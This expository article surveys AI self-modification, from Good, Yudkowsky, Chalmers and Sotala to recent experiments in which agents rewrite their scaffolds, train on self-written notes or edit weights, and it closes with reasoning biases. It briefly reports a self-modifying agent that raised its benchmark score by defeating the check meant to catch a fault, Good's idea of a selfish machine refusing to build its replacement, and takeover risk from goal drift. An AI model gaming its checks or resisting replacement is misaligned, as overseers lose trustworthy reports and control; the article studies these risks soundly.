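# Self-modification in AI: removing reasoning biases and adding new modules

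## The claim that an AI could redesign its own reasoning

Self-modification, in artificial intelligence (AI), is a lasting change that a system makes to its own code, weights or architecture, or to those of the copy that replaces it. Computer scientists have dreamed of software that improves itself since their field began (Yampolskiy, 2015). A person who learns that she is overconfident can try to allow for it, but she cannot directly change whatever in her brain causes it. An AI consists of files on a computer, and it can change them if it has permission to write to them. Some writers have concluded that an AI could correct faults in its thinking that people have to live with, adopt formal reasoning (inference by explicit rules whose steps a machine can check), and give itself new parts for problems that the human brain handles badly.

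### What there is to modify

An assistant program that answers a household's e-mail, for example, is built around a model that takes in text and produces text. In current systems the model is a neural network, which consists of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine whether a reply is polite or rude. Around the model is the scaffold, an ordinary program that fetches the mail, puts standing instructions in front of each message, keeps a file of notes and sends the reply. The architecture is the way all these parts are arranged and connected. Adding a second model that checks every reply before it is sent changes the architecture but not the existing weights.

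The assistant can improve its work in several ways, most of which are not self-modification. It may spend ten minutes instead of ten seconds on a letter from the tax office, but it will handle the next letter with the same system. It may record that the dentist has moved, which is learning in the everyday sense and adds knowledge without changing the procedure that uses it. Engineers may retrain the model on last year's mail, which changes the weights, but the engineers chose that change. Self-modification begins when the assistant notices that it keeps underestimating how long repairs take, and itself rewrites the part of its scaffold that makes the estimates or starts a training run on its own weights. The boundary is not always clear, because a line that the assistant adds to its own standing instructions is partly knowledge and partly program.

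Recursive self-improvement, a narrower category still, is self-modification that makes a system better at making its next modification. Getting better at spotting programming errors would improve the assistant's skill at rewriting programs, but estimating repair times more accurately would not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew this distinction in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He divides any process of improvement into an improver and the content base it works on. Human culture has grown faster and faster because new knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the improver, the human brain, has stayed roughly constant. He calls such processes weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, gains in the content also improve the improver, and he knew of no example in nature.

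### Good, Yudkowsky and Chalmers

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British statistician I. J. Good proposed bringing a machine up to human ability, teaching it "its own construction" and then asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He thought a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

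Good's better-known argument followed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

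Good's argument applies whether the machine alters itself or builds a successor, but Yudkowsky focused on self-alteration. He coined the term "seed AI" for a system designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He stressed that people are poorly equipped for this by comparison, since we can think about our thoughts but not about our individual neurons. He expected a weak AI to be weak at improving itself too, and human programmers to do nearly all the work in the early stages.

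In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified the weak point in Good's reasoning as what he called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The eventual gain in intelligence depends heavily on this assumption. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, forty-nine generations give more than a hundredfold increase. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Even an endless series of such generations would end up only about 21% above the starting point.

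Chalmers also showed that the argument does not depend on a single quantity called intelligence. Let G be some measurable capacity, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G that a system x can create in another system. An explosion in G requires that G′(x) exceed G(x) for the system that starts the series, and that G′ rise at least in proportion to G from there on. For the explosion to matter, a second capacity H that people care about must also rise once G has risen far enough. He suggests programming ability as a candidate for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. Distinguishing the two is useful in discussing self-modification because an AI might keep getting better at rewriting programs and still reason badly about medicine or money.

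### Sotala's catalogue of advantages

Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the University of Helsinki and an associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked the more concrete question of how a mind on a computer might outdo a human one. His survey, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), covers two kinds of digital mind. An upload is a hypothetical human mind run as software, while an artificial general intelligence is designed by people and need not resemble the human mind. The survey sorts the possible advantages of digital minds into four groups.

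The first group of advantages is in hardware. A mind that runs 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month of thinking time every year. The second is self-improvement, which covers better algorithms, new mental modules and changes to the mind's own motivation, such as removing boredom. The third is co-operation. A digital mind can copy itself easily, and copies that share all their goals have no reason to cheat one another. The last group is human handicaps, which Sotala traces to limited computing power, false assumptions, our habit of treating every mind as a human one, and beliefs that help our social standing more than they help us find the truth.

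Three of these claims bear on reasoning. The first is that a digital mind could improve its own algorithms, the step-by-step procedures by which it works. In the simplest case, it finds a paper describing a faster version of a procedure it already uses and switches to that version. To show how much room for improvement there can be, Sotala cites a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Performance on a benchmark production-planning problem improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003; faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. These figures show that a procedure in everyday use can be very far from the best one available. But they concern one well-defined kind of mathematical problem, and people found the improvements, so the figures don't show whether a program could find better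 algorithms for itself.

The second claim concerns mental modules, parts of a mind that specialise in one kind of information. Many problems in computer science are intractable in general but can be solved efficiently in special cases that have some regularity a specialised module can exploit. Sotala infers that a mind able to design new modules for itself, perhaps including a sense for program code, might eventually outperform biological minds in any domain, even on equal hardware. A better module for designing modules would matter most because it would improve every module made after it, which is a small-scale form of recursive self-improvement.

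The third advantage is freedom from human biases. A reasoning bias is a systematic departure of judgements from a stated standard, such as logic, probability theory or the facts. For example, people asked how much a company will have grown in five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has been growing so far, and treat the result as an answer to the harder one. Sotala suggests that a digital mind might edit the rule of thumb that makes this substitution. He mentions two routes to this advantage. An upload would have to remove the biases it inherited from its human original, whereas a designed AI might never have had them, so it would need self-modification for this purpose only if it acquired biases of its own.

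### Why better reasoning counts as a danger

Sotala lists the removal of reasoning biases among the sources of catastrophic risk, even though it is usually beneficial, because it may help digital minds accumulate more optimisation power than humans have. He calls anything that may have this effect an "advantage". Optimisation power is the general ability to achieve one's goals by any means, including allies, resources and the ability to get more of both. It is broader than intelligence, which he defines as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in a wide range of environments.

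The definition does not specify what the goals are, and clearer reasoning helps a mind pursue good and bad ends alike. The catastrophe Sotala has in mind requires two conditions: digital minds, as a group, gain more optimisation power than humanity, and their goals differ greatly from humanity's. He thinks the second condition is a serious possibility because human preferences are complex and poorly understood, so perhaps only a narrow range of goals would, if achieved, lead to results that people would welcome. His list of advantages is relevant only to the first condition.

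Sotala suspected that discussions of digital minds had given too much attention to the "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes dominant before people have time to react. He also worried about minds that develop over years or decades and stay weak until some breakthrough shifts the balance of power in their favor.

In a commentary on the paper for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher found the case for large advantages reasonably powerful, but the step from there to an explosion or to doom rather sketchy. The advantages must be of the right kind, since a machine could excel at a hundred useful tasks without being any better at designing machines. Sotala himself said it was an open question how far digital minds could realise these advantages. He returned to the question in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, which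 is about how much more capable than humans AI could become, and how easily.

### Uploads and designed AI

A mind must understand its own construction before it can change itself sensibly. Sotala therefore expected self-modification to be harder for uploads than for AIs. Engineers can build an AI to be easy to understand and alter, and it could even read its own design documents. An upload has no such documents because it is a copy of a brain, which nobody designed, and neuroscience may not fully understand the brain by the time copying one becomes possible.

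Yudkowsky's account of evolution suggests why the brain would be hard to redesign. A human engineer can make two changes at once that are useful only together, but natural selection hardly ever can, because each change has to be useful when it appears. The likely result is a vast number of local adjustments to a basic plan that is never overhauled. Chalmers adds that emulating a brain more exactly makes the copy more faithful but no more intelligent.

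Uploads could modify themselves by imitating the effects of drugs or neurosurgery in software. They could also use trial and error, making thousands or even millions of copies of themselves, altering each in a different way, testing them at length and deleting those that came out worse. This method requires little understanding of how their minds work, but it does require tests that catch slow-acting harm.

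Sotala's contrast depends on the claim that engineers can build an AI that is easy to understand, which does not mean that they will. Chalmers doubted that direct programming would be the successful route to human-level AI, and thought that learning or artificial evolution should be able to produce it. A trained network has documentation of its architecture but very little explanation of what its individual weights do, so in that respect it is closer to the upload than to Sotala's designed AI. Sotala recognized that several of the advantages, including removing biases and designing new modules, shrink to the degree that minds turn out to be hard to understand and modify, and that progress might be slow if there is no compact theory of intelligence.

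### The argument in six premises

Sotala's survey does not present his case as a single argument, but the part about reasoning needs roughly the following premises.

1. *Human reasoning has correctable faults.* This is false if the apparent faults are already the best that any reasoner could manage with the same limited time and information.
2. *An AI can reach and change the parts of itself that produce such faults.* This is false if a fault is spread so widely through the system that there is no part to change without damage to everything else.
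3. *Formal methods and specialised parts would do better than what they replace.* This is false if formal methods need more computation than real problems allow, or if new parts disrupt the old ones.
4. *The AI can tell a good change from a bad one.* This is false if the judgement that approves the change suffers from the very fault under repair.
5. *The AI's goals survive the change.* This is false if a change to the way the system reasons also alters what it pursues, or if the system ends up, through what Sotala calls wireheading, merely seeming to itself to achieve its goals.
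6. *The gains add up.* This is false if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, or costs as much in one area as it brings in another.

If all six premises hold, an AI could make itself reason far better than people do while keeping its original goals. Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. For example, the sixth is not needed to show that an AI could remove one bias, once, with no further gains. The fifth premise is unusual because its failure would defeat the AI's own purpose in modifying itself without making the outcome any safer for people. A system whose goals drift while its reasoning improves still gains optimisation power, and it may use that power for ends that neither its makers nor its earlier self chose.

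## What present AI systems can change in themselves

The second premise of the argument is that an AI can change the parts of itself that produce its faults. Researchers have begun to test this by giving language models access to their own parts. In some experiments, the model rewrites its scaffold, and anyone can undo the change by restoring the old file. In others, it writes material for its own further training. This training changes the weights, but neither the model nor anyone else chooses their individual values. In late 2026, a model edited its own weights directly, with training switched off.

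### Rewriting the scaffold

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program. A coding agent is a language model whose scaffold lets it read, write and run code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so their system tests each change on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems. They take from Darwin the idea of keeping many variants instead of always building on the newest.

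A run starts with one deliberately simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing whole files. At the start of each of the 80 rounds that follow, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The choice is partly random. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, including failures, and proposes one new feature that would help. The system then gives the parent this proposal as an ordinary programming task, and the parent creates a child by making the change to its own code.

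The system tests the child agent on ten benchmark tasks, and on more if it does well. The child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. It does not have to beat its parent, because a later agent may need a feature that brings no gain now.

The agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks in existing Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, whose tasks cover several programming languages. The improvements included better tools for editing files, better handling of long texts and a step in which the agent reviews proposed solutions. Many of them also helped when the scaffold used a different model, which suggests that they were not specific to one model.

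Two control runs show where the gains came from. In one, the original agent made every modification, so later improvements could not affect how modifications were made. In the other, the system kept no archive, and each agent built on the latest version only. The full system outperformed both. The first comparison matters more for the claim about self-modification because it suggests that, at least over 80 rounds, an improved agent was better at making the next improvement.

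This is to be expected if Chalmers's capacity G is programming ability, because the agent modifies itself by programming. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a higher score on coding benchmarks indicates a better ability to self-modify. In the Polyglot run, that link was indirect because the agents solved the test problems with OpenAI's o3-mini but rewrote themselves with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score therefore measured how well the scaffold worked with o3-mini.

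The weights of the underlying models never changed, so the best agent at the end of the SWE-bench run was the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a better program around it. The agents also could not edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. In Yudkowsky's terms, part of the improver had moved into the content it worked on, but the part that does the thinking had not. In a separate experiment, one variant raised its score by defeating the check meant to catch a fault.

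Human researchers improved the rule for choosing parents. Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argued in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. An agent that solves many test problems may have a program so tangled that its children rarely improve on it, while a weaker one may be easy to extend. Their system therefore judges an agent by the results of all its descendants, a measure named after the biologist Julian Huxley's notion of a clade. It found better coding agents with less computing time.

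### Writing one's own training data

A better scaffold cannot teach the model inside it anything lasting. That requires changing the model's weights, usually by training. A program runs the network on an example, normally one chosen by people, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and moves all the weights a little in the better direction. The list of these directions is called the gradient, and the program that applies them is called the optimizer.

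In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) let a language model write its own training material and choose some of the training settings. *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, compares their method, SEAL, to a student rewriting notes before an exam. SEAL has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit" containing restatements of the facts, conclusions that follow from them, and sometimes settings for the training run, such as the size of each step. An ordinary optimizer then trains the model on this material, and the researchers test the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage.

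The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model produces several candidates for the same passage, the system tests how each one affects the model's answers, and the model then trains on the candidates that led to better answers. Within this narrow task, the process fits the definition of recursive self-improvement because the model gets better at writing the material it will learn from next.

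The main test used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and passages from a standard set of reading questions. The unmodified model answered about 33% of the questions correctly without seeing the passages, and training it on the passages hardly helped. Training it on notes it wrote after the outer loop had run raised the figure to 47%, slightly better than training it on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. A second test used a small set of visual puzzles, which the researchers picked because some training recipe was known to solve them. A smaller model learned to choose its own recipe, and its success rate rose from 20% before the outer loop to 72.5% after.

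Zweiger and colleagues also report that the model's answers about earlier passages gradually got worse as they applied one self-edit after another. Broadly, this forgetting happens because all the passages share the same weights, the optimizer changes whichever weights help with the current passage, and the reward has no term for retaining earlier knowledge. An assistant that trained itself every night on the day's letters might answer questions about those letters well but lose information from last month's.

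In SEAL, a model chooses what to learn by writing sentences such as "the bridge opened in 1932", but gradient descent determines which of the model's billions of numbers change to store the information. Much of what the model gained in the reading experiment was knowledge about particular passages. A reasoning fault lies instead in the procedure the model follows. To remove one this way, the model would have to write examples of reasoning without the fault, and training might not pick up the right feature of them.

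### Editing another model's weights

The alternative to training is to write new weights directly into the network. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which one model did this to another. They use "weight-space programming" to mean a general-purpose language model reading and writing a network's weights without an optimizer. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, mainly edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion weights.

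On mathematics problems, the small model tended to fall into a loop, repeating the same text until it ran out of tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. Of 96 answers in an initial sample, 85 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra received a programming environment for inspecting and changing the small model's weights, a supply of practice problems, and up to 50 rounds in which it could run the model. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the post, describes how Astra traced the loops to a repeated signal that the network's 15th and 19th layers were writing, and weakened that signal.

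The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a test of simpler word problems. The model also followed instructions better, scoring 62.3% instead of 21.0% on the researchers' test. The share of mathematics answers that reached the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

These are large gains for a small edit, but Qwen3.5-0.8B could already do much of the mathematics and was held back by looping. As a control, Takehi and his co-authors gave Astra a second small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. The best result was a rise from 6.8% to 7.7% on MATH-500. According to IT之家, they concluded that the method can remove an obstacle to abilities a model already has, but may not be able to create abilities it lacks.

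People can make such repairs too. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, studied loops in the Gemma 4 models, which can break down when someone asks for a long list, such as all 88 constellations. The loops appeared at rates of up to 95%. The researchers switched off layers and then measured the influence of single neurons, the units of the network, to look for a place where a small edit could stop the loops. They concluded that editing one neuron can fix repetition loops, but on whether such an edit would cure these loops in general, they answered "Probably not." Repetition seems to be an unusually local fault, and so well suited to weight editing, but even here a local repair may leave the wider problem in place.

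How much Astra understood is disputed. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit which improves a benchmark score may come from search rather than understanding, because an editor with dozens of trial runs can try plausible changes and keep the one that works. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who took no part in the work, says he thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

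The repair is real under either explanation, and a system that fixed itself by informed trial and error would still be modifying itself. But search works only where success can be recognised by a test that is easy to run, such as a program that counts how often a model fails to stop writing. The MIT experiment also left open whether a model can repair itself this way, because the model being repaired was thousands of times smaller than the one editing it.

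### Editing one's own weights

Later that month Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reported an experiment in which a model edited itself. They used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, and three smaller models from the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion.

A session begins with a message to the model that the weights it is about to edit are its own. Its task is to become better at competition mathematics by changing them. It receives its graded answers to 256 practice problems, including how many ran out of tokens and how often the finished ones were right. On each turn, it can run code that reads and changes a copy of its weights, have the network answer practice problems with or without the current edit, or look at hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. It has 200 runs of code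 and 20 runs of the network, and at the end it submits an edit or withdraws. The model doing the reasoning keeps its original weights throughout, so a bad edit cannot impair its reasoning during the session.

The framework blocks training by rejecting any code that computes gradients or starts an optimizer. It also rejects changes to the first and last parts of the network, and changes that only multiply a whole table of weights by one number. Scaling a table this way could make the model's answers more or less random overall. Every edit must therefore come from code that the model itself has written.

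To judge an edit, the model can ask for what Fan and colleagues call a paired test. The edited and the unedited network answer the same problems with the same random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance element in their wording. For problem *i*, let dᵢ be the share of correct answers with the edit minus the share without it. If one of three answers was right before and two are right now, dᵢ is 1/3. The estimated effect of the edit is the mean of dᵢ over all *m* problems, and its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have shifted the mean, is

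√( Σ(dᵢ − mean)² / (m(m − 1)) ).

Pairing controls for differences in difficulty between problems, which would otherwise hide a small effect. Some chance variation remains, because the same weights with the same seed can still produce different answers. A single answer that turns from wrong to right is therefore weak evidence that the change helped.

#### The first edits

In its first session, the 27B model read one of its looping answers, which ended by repeating "The final answer is 6. I will write it out" and two more sentences. It found that its hidden states returned to nearly the same values every 32 tokens. It edited ten tables of weights to try to weaken the loop. The edit helped on ten looping problems the model had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty, and the model withdrew it.

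The tests in that session were slow because each answer could run to 16,384 tokens. For a second session the researchers set the limit at 4,096, which left time for many more tests. At this limit 80.5% of the initial answers ran out of tokens, although nearly all the finished ones were correct. The model compared its hidden states in finished and unfinished answers. It first edited late layers, where the two differed most, but these edits did harm in most of its tests. It then moved to layer 8 of 64, where a much smaller edit did better in all three of its tests.

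That edit replaces each of two matrices W, tables of weights through which layer 8 writes its output, with

W − 0.05uuᵀW.

The vector u is a direction in the space of hidden states, scaled to length one. The model obtained it by averaging the layer-8 states of 20 finished answers, averaging those of 20 unfinished ones, and taking the difference between the two averages. The original matrix W turns an input x into the output y = Wx. The number uᵀy measures how far y points along u, and u(uᵀy) is the part of y that lies along u. The new matrix outputs y − 0.05u(uᵀy) instead, which shrinks that part by 5%, for example from 2 to 1.9, and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. This is a rank-one edit because the subtracted matrix can produce outputs along only one direction.

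Accuracy rose slightly, from 57.2% to 58.3%, on 490 problems that no session had seen, with eight answers to each and the full limit of 16,384 tokens. An edit with no effect would produce a gain at least this large about 4% of the time (one-sided p = 0.038).

#### The smaller models

The 2B model made no edits. Nine in ten pieces of code it wrote failed, and one of its outputs described it as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model made edits, mostly by guesswork. In each of its 17 paired tests, the unedited network solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited one solved none. The model still kept adding changes until they affected 240 tables of weights, and it withdrew them only at the very end.

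The 9B model added random noise to parts of its last layers and tested the result only on problems it already got wrong, so the test could not detect a loss of accuracy. The model concluded that its changes had made things worse or had no effect, but submitted them anyway. Its accuracy on 200 held-out problems fell from 47.5% to zero. All the sizes had the same tools, including a helper that performs the rank-one edit, so the smaller models failed because they could not run a sensible experiment on themselves and act on the result.

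Fan and colleagues say that the ability to rewrite oneself "emerges with scale", but their comparison of four model sizes supports this less firmly than that wording suggests. Each smaller model had one complete session on its own weights, while the 27B model had several. At the token limit that all four sizes shared, the 27B model did not improve itself either, though it behaved better than the others by noticing that its edit did not work and withdrawing it. Its successful edits came from sessions with a lower token limit, which the smaller models never had.

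#### Eight checked sessions

The larger gains came from a second version of the experiment, in which the model could compare up to four edits at once. Before the model submitted an edit, the framework tested it on 256 practice problems reserved for this test. The model saw the result and decided whether to go ahead. It submitted an edit in three of the first eight sessions and withdrew in the other five.

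| Session | What the model did | Held-out accuracy (original: 57.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised the time-step bias by 3.0 in 7 layers | 57.8%, not a significant gain |
| 2 | Subtracted five times the part along one direction in layer 63 | 61.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | Rejected every edit it tried | No edit |
| 5, 6 | Changed decay rates, then withdrew after the check | No edit |
| 8 | Raised the time-step bias by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | 63.8% |

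The time-step bias in session 8 belongs to the linear-attention layers, which carry a running summary of the text so far. According to the model, a higher bias makes old content fade from that summary faster, so long chains of reasoning get stuck less often. The most successful edit was therefore a uniform change to one setting in 48 places. The edit in session 2 was stronger than the earlier trim at layer 8, because it subtracted five times a component, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large.

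Both edits mainly helped answers finish. With the original weights, 33.6% of answers ran out of tokens, compared with 26.1% after the session 8 edit. About 86% of finished answers were correct for both models, which gives no sign that the edited model reasoned better within the answers it completed. This does not prove that the reasoning stayed exactly the same, because the additional finished answers may have come from harder problems. Some of the gain might disappear with a higher token limit.

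The gains also did not build on one another, because every session started from the original weights. Fan and colleagues write that over the eight sessions "the model in use only gets better". This was the case because each submitted edit replaced the previous one, and the three happened to come in rising order. Three different results fall in rising order by chance one time in six. If session 8, which produced the best edit, had come first, the same rule would have replaced that edit with a worse one.

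The experiment did not test whether an edited model can edit itself again and improve further, which is the question that matters for recursive self-improvement. The paper opens with Alan Turing's 1947 remark that letting a machine alter its own instructions provides the mechanism for learning from experience. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes that Turing's sentence continued, "but this of course does not get us very far."

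#### Repairing a damaged copy

In another task, the researchers damaged a copy of each model. In the 27B copy, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers whose spread was 200 times that of the normal weights. Weaker noise had hardly affected the model, but this noise left it unable to solve anything. They told the editor only that some values were corrupt.

After several unsuccessful attempts, the 27B model compared the largest weight with the typical weight in each of many matrices. The largest was 1,397 times the typical weight in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 times in any other. The model then reduced every weight above 15 times the typical size to that limit, both in the damaged matrix and in 19 others it had flagged. Accuracy on 200 held-out problems rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Accuracy reached 55.0% when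 the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, so the changes to the other 19 had reduced the improvement.

The repair also improved the copy's scores on tasks that were not used to make it, which shows that the model had removed a fault rather than tuned the copy to a set of mathematics problems. On six tests with images, the damaged copy scored 7.3% overall, the repaired copy 70.2% and the healthy model 84.3%.

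Calling this self-repair is a stretch, however, because a healthy model did all the reasoning. The damaged copy could not answer a single problem, so it could hardly have done that reasoning itself. This approach may be good enough for a system that keeps a sound copy of itself, though such a system could usually just restore that copy. Faults of reasoning are different because a model that has one usually has it in every copy, including the copy that does the diagnosing.

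It is still uncertain how far to trust the results. All the evidence comes from one team and one family of models, and The Rio Times, whose automated newsroom covered the paper, had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026. The team did report its failed sessions and fixed the main test in advance. In the first version of the experiment, nothing stopped a model from opening files it was not meant to see, so the team checked all 573 pieces of code from that version for cheating and found none. The team also recommends that a person confirm every self-edited model after it has been tested for safety as well as skill, but the team's own tests measured only skill.

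The MIT work on editing other networks has drawn more follow-up. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) asked models to write programs for three miniature Atari games, both in Python and directly as the weights of a small network. According to its subtitle, leading models can "Compile Programs into Weights and Read Input Layers". This supports part of the MIT post, but not the claim that a model can improve itself.

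### Why code is easier to change on purpose

The same experiment illustrates how editing code differs from editing weights. A simple strategy for a miniature Atari game, such as moving towards the ball, fits into a few lines of Python. To make the program move away from the ball instead, a programmer can find the line that compares two positions and reverse the comparison. The network in the experiment has 600 inputs, two layers of 32 units and 6 outputs, which makes more than 20,000 weights. The same decision may depend on thousands of these unlabelled numbers.

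*WeightBench* (2026), which tests language models as weight editors, points out that different weights can represent the same function. If two units in a layer swap places, along with all their connections, the network behaves exactly as before. A layer of 32 units can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways without changing what the network does. Programs with different text can also do the same thing, but a programmer's names and comments usually show what each part is for, and language models have been trained on a great deal of code written for people to read.

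Attempts to read weights have succeeded largely where labels were available. In an MIT experiment, Astra recognised games from the weights of small networks, but the prompt explained what each input stood for, such as obstacles or rewards, and the first layer's weights lined up with squares on the game's grid. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* treats this as a reason for caution. The middle of a large model has no such grid, so an editor has to find out by experiment what a direction among the hidden states stands for.

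The 27B model's attempts show how uncertain such discoveries are. It reasoned sensibly that it should act where finished and unfinished answers differed most, but that was the wrong place. The edit at layer 8 worked better, although the model had chosen that layer by guessing. Fan and colleagues observe that each edit is a short program that people can read and undo, like a change to ordinary software. This is useful, but a person can't learn from "raise this bias by 0.5 in 48 layers" why the edit helped or what else it altered.

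Changes to an agent's scaffold still need testing, even though its code is readable, because the scaffold acts through a model that is not transparent. Zhang and colleagues note that a new tool that looks helpful may confuse an agent, depending on how its model was trained. The advantage of code is that an agent can form a reasonable idea of what a change will do before trying it, and can trace an error to a particular line if that idea was wrong.

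Sotala describes a designed AI that reads its own documentation and corrects the faulty part. This is a fair description of how current systems can modify their scaffolds, but a poor one of how they can modify their weights. The faults that models have so far repaired in weights were easy to notice: answers that never ended, or a number far out of line with its neighbours. A biased judgement is harder to notice because it usually arrives as a complete and fluent answer. To find a direction for bias the way the 27B model found one for unfinished answers, an editor would need sets of biased and unbiased answers, and would therefore already have to be able to tell them apart.

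## Reasoning biases in people and in AI systems

An AI must recognise its own biases before it can correct them, and one wrong answer is not enough to show a bias. Suppose the household assistant expects a boiler repair to take two days and it takes four. The assistant may not have known that the spare part was out of stock, in which case the error came from ignorance and the missing fact would have corrected the estimate. Or the error may be random, with some estimates too short and others too long by about as much, so that the errors cancel out over many repairs. If the assistant has the relevant facts and its estimates are still too short on average, it has a bias, which psychologists call the planning fallacy.

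Whether an answer is biased also depends on the standard. For repair times, the standard is how long the repairs actually took. For the framing effect, a change of answer when only the wording changes, the standard is consistency. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, give the example of a model that prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The two are equivalent, so a tester can detect the bias without knowing whether the treatment is any good. Other standards are vaguer. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) treats weighing evidence against an existing belief equally as the unbiased response, but a careful reasoner would first ask how reliable each piece of evidence is.

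Many tests of language models compare answers to two versions of a question. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 tests for 30 biases. One is anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls an estimate toward it. The control question asks what percentage to allocate to some purpose, and the other version first asks whether it should be more than 74%. The bias score is the average difference between the answers, converted to a scale from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model's answers shifted in the direction people's usually do, a negative score means they shifted the opposite way, and zero means the extra number made no difference. Repetition evens out random error, and ignorance cannot explain the difference because both versions contain the same relevant facts. A critic could still object that it is sensible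 for a model to treat the 74% as a hint about what the questioner expects.

### Three sources of human bias

Sotala attributes some biases to the brain's limited computing power, combined with rules of thumb whose assumptions no longer fit the world. As a result, people often answer an easier question than the one they were asked, as in his example of the growing company. Jonathan Evans and colleagues demonstrated this in 1983 with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with two arguments that both begin "All students read." One adds that some people who read also write essays, and concludes that some students write essays. The other adds that some people who read are professors, and concludes that some students are professors. Neither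 conclusion follows, because the readers in the second premise need not include any students, but people accept the argument about essays far more often. In Evans's experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time, apparently because they judged whether the conclusion was true instead of whether it followed.

Sotala adds that people with higher general intelligence tend to be less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the feeling of having known the outcome all along. He infers that limited computing power causes at least some human biases.

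People also tend to model every other mind on a human one. In 1996, the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil had people read and retell short stories about God. When asked directly, participants generally said that God can attend to any number of things at once. But when they retold a story in which God answers two prayers, they often had him finish answering one before turning to the other. Sotala expects this habit to mislead people about AI. Sotala also thinks that an AI may start without good models of human behaviour, and that uploads that modify themselves may no longer understand people who have not.

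The remaining source is social advantage. A belief can benefit the person who holds it even if it is false, for example by helping them persuade others to become allies. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this idea in 2019 by giving people an intelligence test and telling some of them that they could later earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those people rated their own performance more highly than the others did, even in private and before they had anyone to convince.

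Sotala writes that a designed AI "might never have the biases in the first place." Each of the three sources gives some reason to agree, since a machine can have more computing power than a brain, has no evolutionary history of guessing what other people think, and needs no allies. But Sotala had in mind an AI that engineers build on their own principles. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and may copy their biases even without the conditions that produced those biases in people.

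### Belief and logic in language models

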